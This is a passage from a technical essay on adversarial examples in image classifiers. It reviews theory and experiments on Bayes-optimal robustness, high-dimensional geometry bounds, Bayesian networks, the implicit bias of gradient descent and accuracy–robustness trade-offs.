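x² = 2 ln(σ₂/σ₁) / (1/σ₁² − 1/σ₂²) = 9.21 / 9,999 ≈ 0.00092

The best boundaries therefore lie about 0.03 from the centre on either side. A classifier that assigns class 1 to points between them and class 2 to all others is wrong only 1.3% of the time, which is the lowest error rate possible. Yet a change of little more than 0.03 can push any point of class 1 over a boundary.

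A designer could make members of class 1 withstand changes of up to 0.4 by moving the boundary out to 0.5. But 38% of class 2 lies within 0.5 of the centre, so the total error rate would rise from 1.3% to 19%.

Richardson and Weiss prove a version of this result for features that take a fixed set of levels, so the effect doesn't require bell curves. If one corner pixel is completely black in every picture of class 1 but can have any brightness in class 2, that pixel is an excellent clue, and the optimal classifier relies on it. Brightening it by a single step makes the picture impossible under class 1, so the classifier has to label it class 2 whatever the rest of the picture shows. The pixel is an extreme case of a *non-robust feature*, the kind of brittle pattern that one of the rival explanations is based on.

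### Who decides the right answer

It is debatable whether the optimal classifier makes a mistake in these cases. Suppose an attacker moves a class 1 point from 0 to 0.04. Among ordinary points at 0.04, class 2 is about 30 times as common as class 1, so "class 2" is the best answer there, even though this particular point came from class 1.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three definitions that treat this case differently. Let f be the classifier's label, c the true label, x the original input and x′ the altered one.

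- *Prediction change:* f(x′) differs from f(x). The classifier changes its answer.
- *Error region:* f(x′) differs from c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the altered input.
- *Corrupted instance:* f(x′) differs from c(x). The classifier no longer gives the original input's true label.

Moving from 0 to 0.04 produces an adversarial example under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition if the true label at 0.04 is the more probable class. A classifier that is right everywhere can't have any adversarial examples under the error-region definition. Richardson and Weiss use the prediction-change definition.

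The definitions usually agree in practice, because most classifiers are accurate and small changes rarely alter what an image shows. They differ for the asymmetric faces. After a small change to a male face, people still see a man, but the image is now more probable under the distribution of female faces than under that of male faces. The optimal classifier has therefore made an error if the true label is what people see, but not if it is the more probable class. It could avoid that error only by doing worse on ordinary images.

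In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) count a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after it. They prove that if the reference is Bayes-optimal, accuracy and robustness don't conflict. The best classifier is then Bayes-optimal, whatever weight a designer gives to each goal.

Under the more common definition, which requires the label to stay the same throughout the neighbourhood of every input, they also need the optimal boundary to stay farther from the data than the attacker can reach. In their example, the data fill two squares separated by an empty strip 2 units wide, and the labels are so noisy that even the best rule is wrong 30% of the time. Resisting changes of up to 1 unit does not raise the error, because the boundary can run down the middle of the strip. Resisting larger changes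 can push the error above 30%. A user study suggests that CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, fails the condition when an attacker may change each colour value by more than about 0.1 of its range. It is unclear whether it also fails at the smaller limits that researchers normally use.

The empty strip also shows that there may be more than one optimal classifier. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples only if the data leave gaps in the input space. Ordinary inputs never fall in these gaps, so two classifiers can disagree there and both have the lowest possible error rate. A designer could fix an error in a gap without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a prior does not make such an error unavoidable.

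### Trained networks compared with the optimum

Richardson and Weiss made two versions of each dataset. In the symmetric version, every sheet had the same noise of 0.01. In the asymmetric version, they added one extra cloud to each class, made of images around a nearly average picture with noise of 0.5. They then let an attacker change images by any amount and recorded the average change needed to cause a misclassification, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For faces, altered images are almost indistinguishable from the originals when this number is below 1.5 and look clearly different when it is around 3.

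The optimal classifier behaved as the theorems predict. An attacker needed an average change of 3.3 in the symmetric set, but only 0.9 in the asymmetric one, to make it mistake a male face for a female one or the reverse. For the digits 0 and 6, the averages were 3.0 and 0.5.

Next they trained convolutional neural networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time, on all 15 symmetric datasets. The networks labelled 98% to 100% of ordinary test images correctly, but in every case they were easier to fool than the optimal classifier. The table gives the average change needed to fool each classifier on five of the tasks. It includes two support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The linear version is limited to a flat boundary, while the RBF (radial basis function) version can form a curved one because it compares each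 new image with stored training examples.

| Task | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear machine | RBF machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

Making the networks wider or deeper did not make them more robust, and neither did training them on more images, up to a million. Even when each class was a single face with added noise, the network learned a fragile rule, while fooling the optimal classifier took large, visible changes. The RBF machine learned a much more robust rule from the same images, so the data must have contained enough information for one. The networks' fragility comes from how they learn, including the implicit bias of their training.

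The ideal observer doesn't make these errors, so they aren't an unavoidable result of good priors. Richardson and Weiss also tried a leading form of adversarial training, and the only setting that made a network robust also made it much less accurate. Robustness doesn't require that loss, because the optimal classifier is both accurate and robust.

The RBF machine is weaker evidence because it was also less accurate. It scored 96% on smiling, where the optimal classifier and the network scored 100%, and on CIFAR-10 it was about 7% less accurate than the networks on average. The experiments therefore leave open whether any practical learner can match the optimal classifier in both accuracy and robustness.

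How far the results apply to real photographs is also uncertain. The artificial images are somewhat blurry, and every task has only two classes. Still, the images are realistic enough that networks trained on the symmetric ones and tested on real portraits were only about 5 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real portraits. On real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, the networks were again fragile and the RBF machines robust. But Richardson and Weiss chose the variances in the artificial data, and they acknowledge that real data may contain asymmetries. If classes of real photographs differ strongly in their smallest variances, an ideal classifier for them would be fragile too. The experiment shows that networks can be fragile when an ideal classifier would be robust, but it doesn't estimate how often an ideal classifier for real photographs would also be fragile.

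### Arguments from high-dimensional geometry

Some researchers have argued that any classifier in a space with thousands of dimensions will have adversarial examples because of the geometry of such spaces. The theorems about matching variances show that high dimension alone isn't enough to guarantee them. The geometric arguments need further assumptions, and whether the arguments apply to an ideal classifier depends on those assumptions.

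In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) assume that the classifier makes at least a few errors. Their data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they searched along the inner sphere, they found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

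This is possible because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Suppose the errors all sit together in a cap around one pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them farthest from the other points. If they make up 1% of the surface, the cap still reaches down almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

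Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is how many standard deviations above the mean one has to go on a bell curve to leave a share μ beyond. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Doubling the distance thus requires about 10,000 times fewer errors.

The bound doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors. On the spheres, such a classifier only has to check whether a point is more or less than 1.15 from the centre, and an attacker would have to move a point by 0.15 toward the other sphere to change the answer. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network that found a perfect rule when it had unlimited data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses a modest amount of data to classify nearly every point correctly, even under attack. The sphere result therefore explains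 why a nearly perfect classifier can be fragile, but it doesn't imply that an ideal one would be.

Classifiers of real images may have more room than classifiers of the spheres to become robust without lowering their error rate. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies 6.59 away from a typical image on average. An ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate required.

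Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derive a bound that covers perfect classifiers as well. They treat an image as a point in a cube with one dimension for each colour value, and assume that each class spreads out widely within the cube. Let U be the highest density a class reaches, where 1 means that it fills the cube evenly. Provided the classifier assigns the class no more than half the cube, a random image from it is either already misclassified or within a distance ε of a different label with a probability of at least

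1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(This is the version by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected an exponent in the original statement.) With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is over 99%. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of size ε = 1, spread evenly, alters each value by less than one brightness step.

The guarantee depends on U, however. If each colour value in a class stays within half of its possible range, U is 2 to the power of 150,528. The formula then guarantees nothing until the change reaches about 47% of the full range for every value, which anyone would notice. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They prove that enlarging MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a block does not alter the smallest change per pixel that can fool every possible classifier. Networks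 with ordinary training nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the spreading assumption on pictures of vegetable seeds, food and computer-generated scenes. They estimated how much of the cube each class occupies and found that the volume shrinks at least exponentially as resolution increases. With these estimates, Shafahi's formula gave a probability below zero, which is uninformative about these images. Attacks did get easier at higher resolution, though. One network, after adversarial training, was the most resistant on the seed pictures at most resolutions. Fooling it at 400 by 400 pixels still took less than a fifth of the mean squared change needed at 64 by 64. The researchers leave open whether this comes from the data and geometry or from the design of neural networks.

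*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function turns a list of random numbers into a picture, where each number controls something like the lighting or the shape of an object. Suppose moving the random numbers by 1 moves the picture by at most L. Then a change of size 2L can alter any classifier's answer on more than 80% of pictures, provided none of its categories covers more than half of them. With 10,000 random numbers and L = 1, that change is about 2% of a typical picture's size. With only 10, it is about two thirds, which is too large to be alarming.

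This theorem covers human vision too, since it applies to any way of sorting pictures into categories. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth function of many random numbers. Bubeck and colleagues also cite human robustness as evidence that a robust classifier exists. Where the theorem applies, real pictures of another category lie very close by, so a small change makes a perfect classifier change its answer, and people would have to change theirs too. The altered panda doesn't fit this account, because nobody takes it for a gibbon.

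Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider data on a thin sheet inside a space with many more dimensions. A classifier can be right everywhere on the sheet but wrong just off it, and many directions lead off the sheet. Richardson and Weiss's symmetric faces are such sheets, yet the optimal classifier for them is robust. The extra directions help an attacker only if the classifier's boundary is badly placed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, similarly treats the bounds for spheres as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

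### Bayesian neural networks

The classifiers so far either were given the true distributions or learned a single rule. A *Bayesian neural network* has an explicit prior over its parameters. Training turns this into a posterior over many possible networks, whose predictions are averaged. The average is uncertain where the networks' predictions differ, which should help against attacks if they differ on strange inputs.

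Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that an idealised classifier has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. First, it must fit its training data perfectly and treat an input the same after any transformation that leaves the label unchanged, such as shifting a digit sideways. Second, its uncertainty must rise quickly enough away from the training examples and their transformed versions. Because the model's output changes continuously, each training example has a small neighbourhood in which the prediction stays correct and confident. Everywhere else the model is uncertain, so no input can make it confidently wrong.

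For the two spheres, the label doesn't change when a point rotates around the centre. A model with this symmetry built in needs only one training example from each sphere, because rotating the two examples produces all the other points.

The result depends on a definition that counts only confident errors. An attacker could still push a picture into the region where the model is unsure, and Shafahi and colleagues note that this would make the classifier less useful even if it never gave a wrong label. Gal and Smith also say they haven't proved that such a model exists. To see how close a real model comes, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers consider the gold standard for computing the posterior. On artificial digits, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2 of its range succeeded 97% of the time against an ordinary network but only 32% against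 the Bayesian one. Random noise of the same size changed the Bayesian network's answer 23% of the time.

Later tests were much less encouraging. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) attacked Bayesian networks on real handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.6% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 99.3% to 1.1% for an ordinary network of the same design. Smaller changes also produced no significant difference between the two. Three faster approximations to the posterior did no better on digits, pictures of clothing or CIFAR-10.

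Feng and colleagues also examined the code behind several earlier claims of robustness and found mistakes in the attacks. In one case, numerical errors had set many gradients to zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. The paper had reported 97% accuracy under attack, and the corrected figure was 2%. They didn't repeat Gal and Smith's experiment with artificial digits, but the attack in that experiment followed one sampled network at a time. Feng and colleagues attacked the average prediction, which they recommend as the stronger test.

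The networks' uncertainty didn't reliably identify attacked images either. The researchers mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers and rejected those with the highest uncertainty. Rejecting images at random would score 50. Against the strongest attack, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60 on digits and 41 on clothing, and the faster methods scored below 30 on every dataset.

These results don't contradict Gal and Smith's theorem, because the networks evidently don't meet its conditions. But they complicate the first test for whether a vulnerability is the price of a good prior, which depends on what an ideal observer "with the same prior and the same evidence" would do. Richardson and Weiss's optimal classifier is built from the true distributions, which no learner has. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is closer to an ideal observer that has only a network's training examples and a prior over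 its parameters, and it is about as easy to fool as an ordinary network. By that standard, some adversarial examples may pass the test.

However, the generic prior over a network's parameters that would lead to these vulnerabilities is not a good one. It contains little of the knowledge that Gal and Smith's conditions require, such as which changes leave a digit the same digit and how far from familiar examples a confident answer is still justified. A better prior could remove these errors without making the classifier worse on ordinary images, at least where the classes are as well separated as Richardson and Weiss's symmetric faces.

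## How a network's learning bias helps it generalize and leaves it fragile

Richardson and Weiss's networks learned fragile rules from images that contained enough information to learn robust ones. Many rules fit those images, so something in the networks' design or training must have favoured the fragile ones. The argument's second premise is that this inductive bias acts as a prior. In one respect it clearly does, because a network without any bias could not learn.

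### Why a learner needs a bias

Suppose three switches control a lamp. The switches have eight possible settings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which settings turn the lamp on. A learner sees whether the lamp is on at six of the settings and has to predict the other two. Whatever it sees, four rules still fit, one for each way of filling the two gaps. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, these four are equally likely now, and any prediction about an unseen setting has a 50% chance of being right. This holds even if, in all six observations, the lamp was on exactly when the first switch was up.

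The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes the example. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version in which every labelling of the inputs is equally likely. Every learning algorithm then has the same expected error on unseen inputs, (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. This is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten, the same as random guessing.

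A learner can do much better with a bias that suits the problem. Suppose it assumes that a single switch controls the lamp. Only six rules fit this assumption, since the lamp can be on when a given switch is up or when it is down. Any two of these rules differ on at least four settings, so if the true rule is among them, six observations rule out the other five and the learner predicts the last two settings correctly. If the true rule is one of the other 250, the same assumption can mislead the learner.

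The theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely, which is a strong claim about the world, so it does not rule out a general-purpose learning algorithm, as people often think it does. Nearly all labellings have no pattern. Patterns can be measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data, and there are far fewer short programs than labellings. Of all the ways to label 1,000 inputs "yes" or "no", fewer than one in a thousand have a program more than ten bits shorter than the plain list of labels. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks fit that structure well. A general preference for simple labellings is enough to learn whenever the true labelling is simple.

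The theorem therefore supports the second premise but not the fourth, that removing a network's weak points always causes a loss elsewhere. A robust learner might do badly only in worlds with random labels, where nobody needs it to do well.

### Where a network's bias comes from

Some of a network's bias comes from its architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so it treats a pattern much the same way wherever it appears. Bias that comes from the training procedure, without anyone building it in, is called *implicit bias*. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) show how closely architecture and training interact by rewriting a linear classifier so that each weight is the difference of two squares. The rewritten model can represent the same classifiers as before, but gradient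 descent, the standard training method of repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error, arrives at a different one. The same procedure can also favour quite different kinds of rules on different training sets.

A network's learning bias is only partly like a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian learner keeps every rule that fits the data and weights each by its prior probability. Gradient descent ends with a single rule, which can depend on the starting weights, the step size and the length of training. A prior about the world can also be checked by counting how often circles and ellipses occur, but there is no such frequency for a tendency toward small weights. Whether that tendency is good depends on the rules it leads to, and a rule can agree with an ideal observer on nearly all ordinary inputs while disagreeing on slightly altered ones.

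### Accurate and fragile for the same reason

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that this happens for a simple kind of network and data. The network has two layers and computes

N(x) = Σ vⱼ × max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Each term is one neuron. It compares the input x with its weights wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ and outputs zero if the result is negative, which is the common ReLU (rectified linear unit) design. The sign of the total determines which of two classes the network assigns to x.

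The data form k clusters in a space with d dimensions. Each cluster's centre is a distance of √d from the origin, the centres are nearly at right angles to one another, and all points in a cluster share a label. The noise around each centre is equal in all directions. Frei and colleagues chose clusters far apart because no training method could produce a robust classifier if examples of opposite classes were close together.

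They studied gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the usual loss functions for classification, the training loss gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing and only their direction settles. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky had established where it settles. Once the network classifies all its training examples correctly with a small enough loss, the direction approaches a stationary point of this problem:

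minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ is the list of all the network's weights and constants, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class. Training tends toward the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Researchers call these maximum-margin solutions. A stationary point is a solution that no tiny adjustment improves, although a better one may exist elsewhere.

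Frei and colleagues show that, in high enough dimensions, every such stationary point is accurate on new examples. The network needs only about k ln²(d) training examples, roughly enough to include every cluster, even if it has far more neurons than it needs. A network that large could easily have memorized its training data without learning anything useful, so the implicit bias acts as a good prior here.

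But every such stationary point is also fragile if there are many clusters and both classes have a fair share of them. A change of order √(d/k) reverses the network's answer on almost every new example. Frei and colleagues also construct a network with one neuron for each cluster, with a threshold that keeps the neuron at zero for examples from other clusters. Reversing this network's answer takes a change larger than √d/8, so with enough clusters it is much more robust than the trained network.

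The harmful change is a combination of the cluster centres. Apart from its sign, it is the same for every example and for every network that the training could produce. This matches the well-known observations that a single pattern can fool a real network on many images and that an attack made for one network often works on another.

Frei and colleagues also compare the network with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. If the clusters are tight, this classifier is just as accurate with the same training data, and fooling it takes a change of order √d. The network's fragility therefore does not come from a lack of training data.

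### An example with 100 clusters

A simplified, linear version of the result has 100 cluster centres in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100 and all at right angles to one another. Half the centres belong to the positive class and half to the negative class. The classifier decides by the sign of w·x, where w is the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones.

At the centre of a positive cluster, the score is 100 × 100 = 10,000, because the other 99 centres contribute nothing. The length of w is √100 × 100 = 1,000, so the centre is 10,000/1,000 = 10 away from the boundary.

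Random noise almost never moves an example that far. If the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, a typical example lies about 100 from its centre, but this displacement spreads over 10,000 directions. Its component along w has a standard deviation of only 1, so the noise would have to move the example ten standard deviations along w to cause a misclassification.

An attacker can put the whole change in the direction that lowers the score. To fool the classifier on a positive example, the attacker subtracts 1% of every positive centre and adds 1% of every negative one. Each of these 100 changes lowers the score by 100, and together they bring it to zero. The total change has a length of 10, a tenth that of the harmless random noise.

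Two centres of opposite classes are √(100² + 100²), or about 141, apart, so an ideal boundary would be about 71 from each. A classifier that picks the nearest centre has this boundary. Min and Vidal (2025) prove in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that the Bayes-optimal classifier for such data is nearly identical to the nearest-centre rule, and that no accurate classifier can be appreciably more robust.

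| Classifier | Distance from a centre to the boundary | Errors on ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of signed centres | 10 | Almost none |
| Nearest centre | About 71 | Almost none |

An ideal observer would not make the fragile classifier's mistakes, and a designer could remove them without losing any accuracy on ordinary examples. By both tests, the mistakes are not an unavoidable result of having a good prior.

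### Why small weights favour a fragile rule

Maximizing a margin can leave a network with a boundary close to its training examples, even though a larger margin means a more distant boundary for a linear classifier. The sum of signed centres is the best linear classifier in the example, because no flat boundary can stay more than 10 away from all 100 centres. A ReLU network can bend its boundary, but training does not make good use of this ability.

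Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) explained in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that training can leave a network fragile because it maximizes a margin defined relative to the size of the weights, which can conflict with maximizing the distance between the examples and the decision boundary.

The 100-cluster example shows how large the conflict can be. If we ignore the noise and require the network to give every centre a score of exactly 1 on the correct side, two neurons are enough, one for each class, each pointing along the sum of its class's centres. At the scale that makes ½‖θ‖² smallest, its value is about 0.14. The robust network of Frei and colleagues has 100 neurons, each with its own weights and a large constant that keeps it at zero for the other clusters. Even at its best scale, each neuron adds about 1, for a total of about 100. A training procedure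 that favours small weights will therefore strongly favour the two-neuron network, in which each neuron handles 50 clusters.

Vardi and colleagues proved a narrower theorem a year before the one about clusters. It covered attacks on the training examples, which had to be nearly at right angles to one another, so there could not be more of them than dimensions. In experiments, they found that the same harmful change still worked on almost all examples in much larger datasets, and that widening the network did not help. Frei and colleagues later extended the theory to new examples and to training sets that can be far larger than the number of dimensions.

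### Averaged features and finer labels

Both theorems describe the network after unlimited training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead followed ordinary gradient descent for a limited number of steps, starting from small random weights. They proved that each neuron's weights approach a multiple of the average of the cluster centres in its class. The network separates the two classes almost perfectly but never learns to distinguish clusters within a class. Min and Vidal had conjectured this result.

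As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose giving the network more detailed labels. They train it to predict an input's cluster rather than which of two classes it belongs to, then add up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class. They prove that gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting classifier withstands input changes of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

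More detailed labels do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues describe another network that predicts every cluster correctly but is as fragile as the one trained with two labels. Gradient descent avoids that solution because of its implicit bias, so the same training method produces a robust network when the labels are more detailed.

They also tested the remedy on real images. They divided the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, and the handwritten digits of MNIST into odd and even. Then they trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on either the two groups or all ten categories. The networks trained on ten categories were more robust at the two-group task, even without any training on altered images.

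Finer labels give a network additional evidence, so someone who thinks fragility comes with a good prior could argue that the network with two labels learned as well as those labels allowed. The nearest-neighbour method casts doubt on this argument because it needs only the two labels. A neural network can also succeed with only those labels if its bias changes.

### A different neuron

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two labels and change the neurons. For an input of length 1, they multiply a neuron's ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. Setting p = 1 gives an ordinary ReLU neuron. A higher p weakens the neuron's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

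In the 100-cluster example, a neuron that points along the average of 50 centres has a cosine of 1/√50, or 0.14, with each centre. With p = 3, its response to each of those centres is 2% of what it would be with ReLU. A neuron that points directly at one centre keeps its full response to that centre, so neurons tend to turn toward individual centres early in training, while their weights are still small. Min and Vidal calculate how large an attack each solution can withstand. For centres of length 100, the limits are again about 10 for the averaged solution and 71 for the one with separate centres.

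Min and Vidal tested the modified neurons on odd and even digits, and on photographs of objects from 256 categories combined into ten arbitrary groups. For the photographs, the network received features that a larger network had extracted. Networks with a higher p were more robust in both tests and slightly more accurate on ordinary images. The digits don't meet the theory's assumptions, though, and the neurons did not learn to represent individual digits. They suspect that the modified network was more robust because it kept more of the differences between images of the same class.

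In 2024 they could only conjecture that training would find the robust solution. The 2025 paper proves it for p above 2 and tight clusters. The proof requires starting weights that random initialization does not normally provide, but in simulations the network also became robust from random starting weights. In a simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, an ordinary ReLU network remained fragile. Increasing its depth to four layers didn't make it robust, and neither did replacing ReLU with the standard function tanh.

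These results show that fragility can come from one particular learning bias without being a consequence of every good bias. The ordinary and modified networks learn from the same examples and labels, and both are accurate on new examples, but only the ordinary one is fragile. Adversarial examples would be unavoidable only if every bias that works well on ordinary inputs had the same weakness, which is false for clustered data.

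A bias toward separate clusters could still do worse on data with a different structure. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the best bias depends on the data, even among linear classifiers that train on altered examples. If an attacker can change every input value by up to ε, the classifier's score can shift by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A single weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.1 both have a Euclidean length of 1, but their sums are 1 and 10, so the attack can shift the second classifier's score ten times as far. Gradient descent favours a small Euclidean length, while coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, favours a small sum.

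In one of Tsilivis and colleagues' simulations, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalized about equally well without an attacker, but coordinate descent did much better under attack. According to their theory, though, gradient descent has the better bias, even under attack, when nearly all inputs matter and each example has only a few non-zero values. So no single bias may be the most robust for every kind of data. This conclusion is weaker than the fourth premise, because developers could still choose a bias that suits their data.

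### From small networks to large ones

The theorems about trained networks cover two-layer networks that choose between two classes, and they require data with very many dimensions. With 100 clusters at right angles and a noise level of 1 in each coordinate, Frei and colleagues' condition holds only above about 8 billion dimensions. In Li and colleagues' theorem, the required number of dimensions grows with the tenth power of the number of clusters. These figures reflect what the researchers could prove, but the effect appears in far fewer dimensions. Li and colleagues observed feature averaging with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

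The assumption of equal noise around every centre is a more serious concern, because real photographs may have the mismatched variances that make even an ideal classifier fragile. If so, a better learning bias would remove only part of the fragility.

Training time also limits what these results can explain. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two neurons and two training examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it, but after t steps the remaining distance is typically proportional to 1/ln(t). At that rate, the distance left after a thousand steps is halved by step one million and halved again by step one trillion. Even a bias that favours robustness may therefore have little effect in practice. A theorem about the end of training may also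 be a poor guide to a network trained for a normal length of time, which makes Li and colleagues' analysis of a limited number of steps especially useful.

A theorem from February 2026 covers deeper networks, but only before training. Daniely and Mehalel prove that, for a given input to a convolutional network with random weights and a fixed number of layers, a single step of gradient descent on the input reverses the network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. If most input values are not close to zero, the size of this step relative to the input is of order 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 1/√d is about 0.26%. The proof requires layers that do not widen much from one to the next and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although the researchers conjecture that similar methods would work for it.

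An untrained network has no expectations about pandas, so its fragility can't be a side effect of having learned what pandas usually look like. Researchers construct a prior over rules by setting a network's weights at random, and this is the closest thing such a network has to an explicit prior. The theorem also implies that, for any given image, at least 95% of that prior belongs to rules whose answer can be reversed by a tiny change to the image, so the prior favours fragile rules from the start.

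Training then replaces the random weights and could in principle remove the fragility, so theorems about random networks cannot explain adversarial examples in trained ones, as Frei and colleagues point out. None of these theorems covers a deep network's training from its random start to the end. For large models, the evidence that the learning bias causes fragility comes from experiments, such as the one in which ResNet18 became more robust when it learned ten categories instead of two.

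## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and computing power

For small networks and clustered data, a better learning bias can remove fragility without reducing accuracy. Large image classifiers are a harder test of the fourth premise, that removing these errors always causes a loss elsewhere. The standard remedy is *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. Networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Researchers disagree about whether this loss comes from the pictures themselves or from too little data, networks that are too small, and poor training methods.

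### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the data. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and consists of one reliable number and many weak ones. The reliable number equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak number is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for class +1 or −η for class −1, where η is a small positive number.

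Suppose there are 10,000 weak numbers and η is 0.03. Each number has the right sign only 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so noise has to move it by three standard deviations to give it the wrong sign. A classifier that uses only this average is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can lower each weak number by that amount. For an input of class +1, this moves the expected average of the weak numbers from 0.03 to −0.03. The reliable number only falls from 1 to 0.94, so it keeps its sign.

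| The classifier uses | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the weak numbers | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The reliable number | 95% | 95% |

Combining the reliable number with the weak ones does not avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness. In ordinary data, the reliable number disagrees with the weak ones for about 5% of inputs, and the weak ones are then almost always right. A classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by following the weak numbers in some of these cases. But an attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of inputs, where following the weak numbers gives the wrong answer. Tsipras and colleagues prove that robust accuracy can therefore be at most 19 times (95/5) the ordinary error rate, which is 76% for a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy and 19% for one with 99%.

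This vulnerability meets both conditions for being the price of a prior. The Bayes-optimal classifier has it, and removing it raises the ordinary error rate from about 0.1% to 5%, however much data the learner has. The Bayes-optimal classifier is also vulnerable on Richardson and Weiss's asymmetric faces, but their symmetric faces allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

In experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples but reduced it when there were many. This is some evidence that a shortage of data isn't the only reason adversarial training reduces accuracy on real images.

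### Brittle patterns in real photographs

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether real photographs also contain non-robust features like these weak numbers. They took an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they chose a new class at random, altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looked full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as ships. The researchers then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

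The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, all pictures of each class had the same wrong label. A network that learned what people see in those pictures would get every ordinary picture wrong, but this one got 43.7% right. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the two results were 87.9% and 64.4%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

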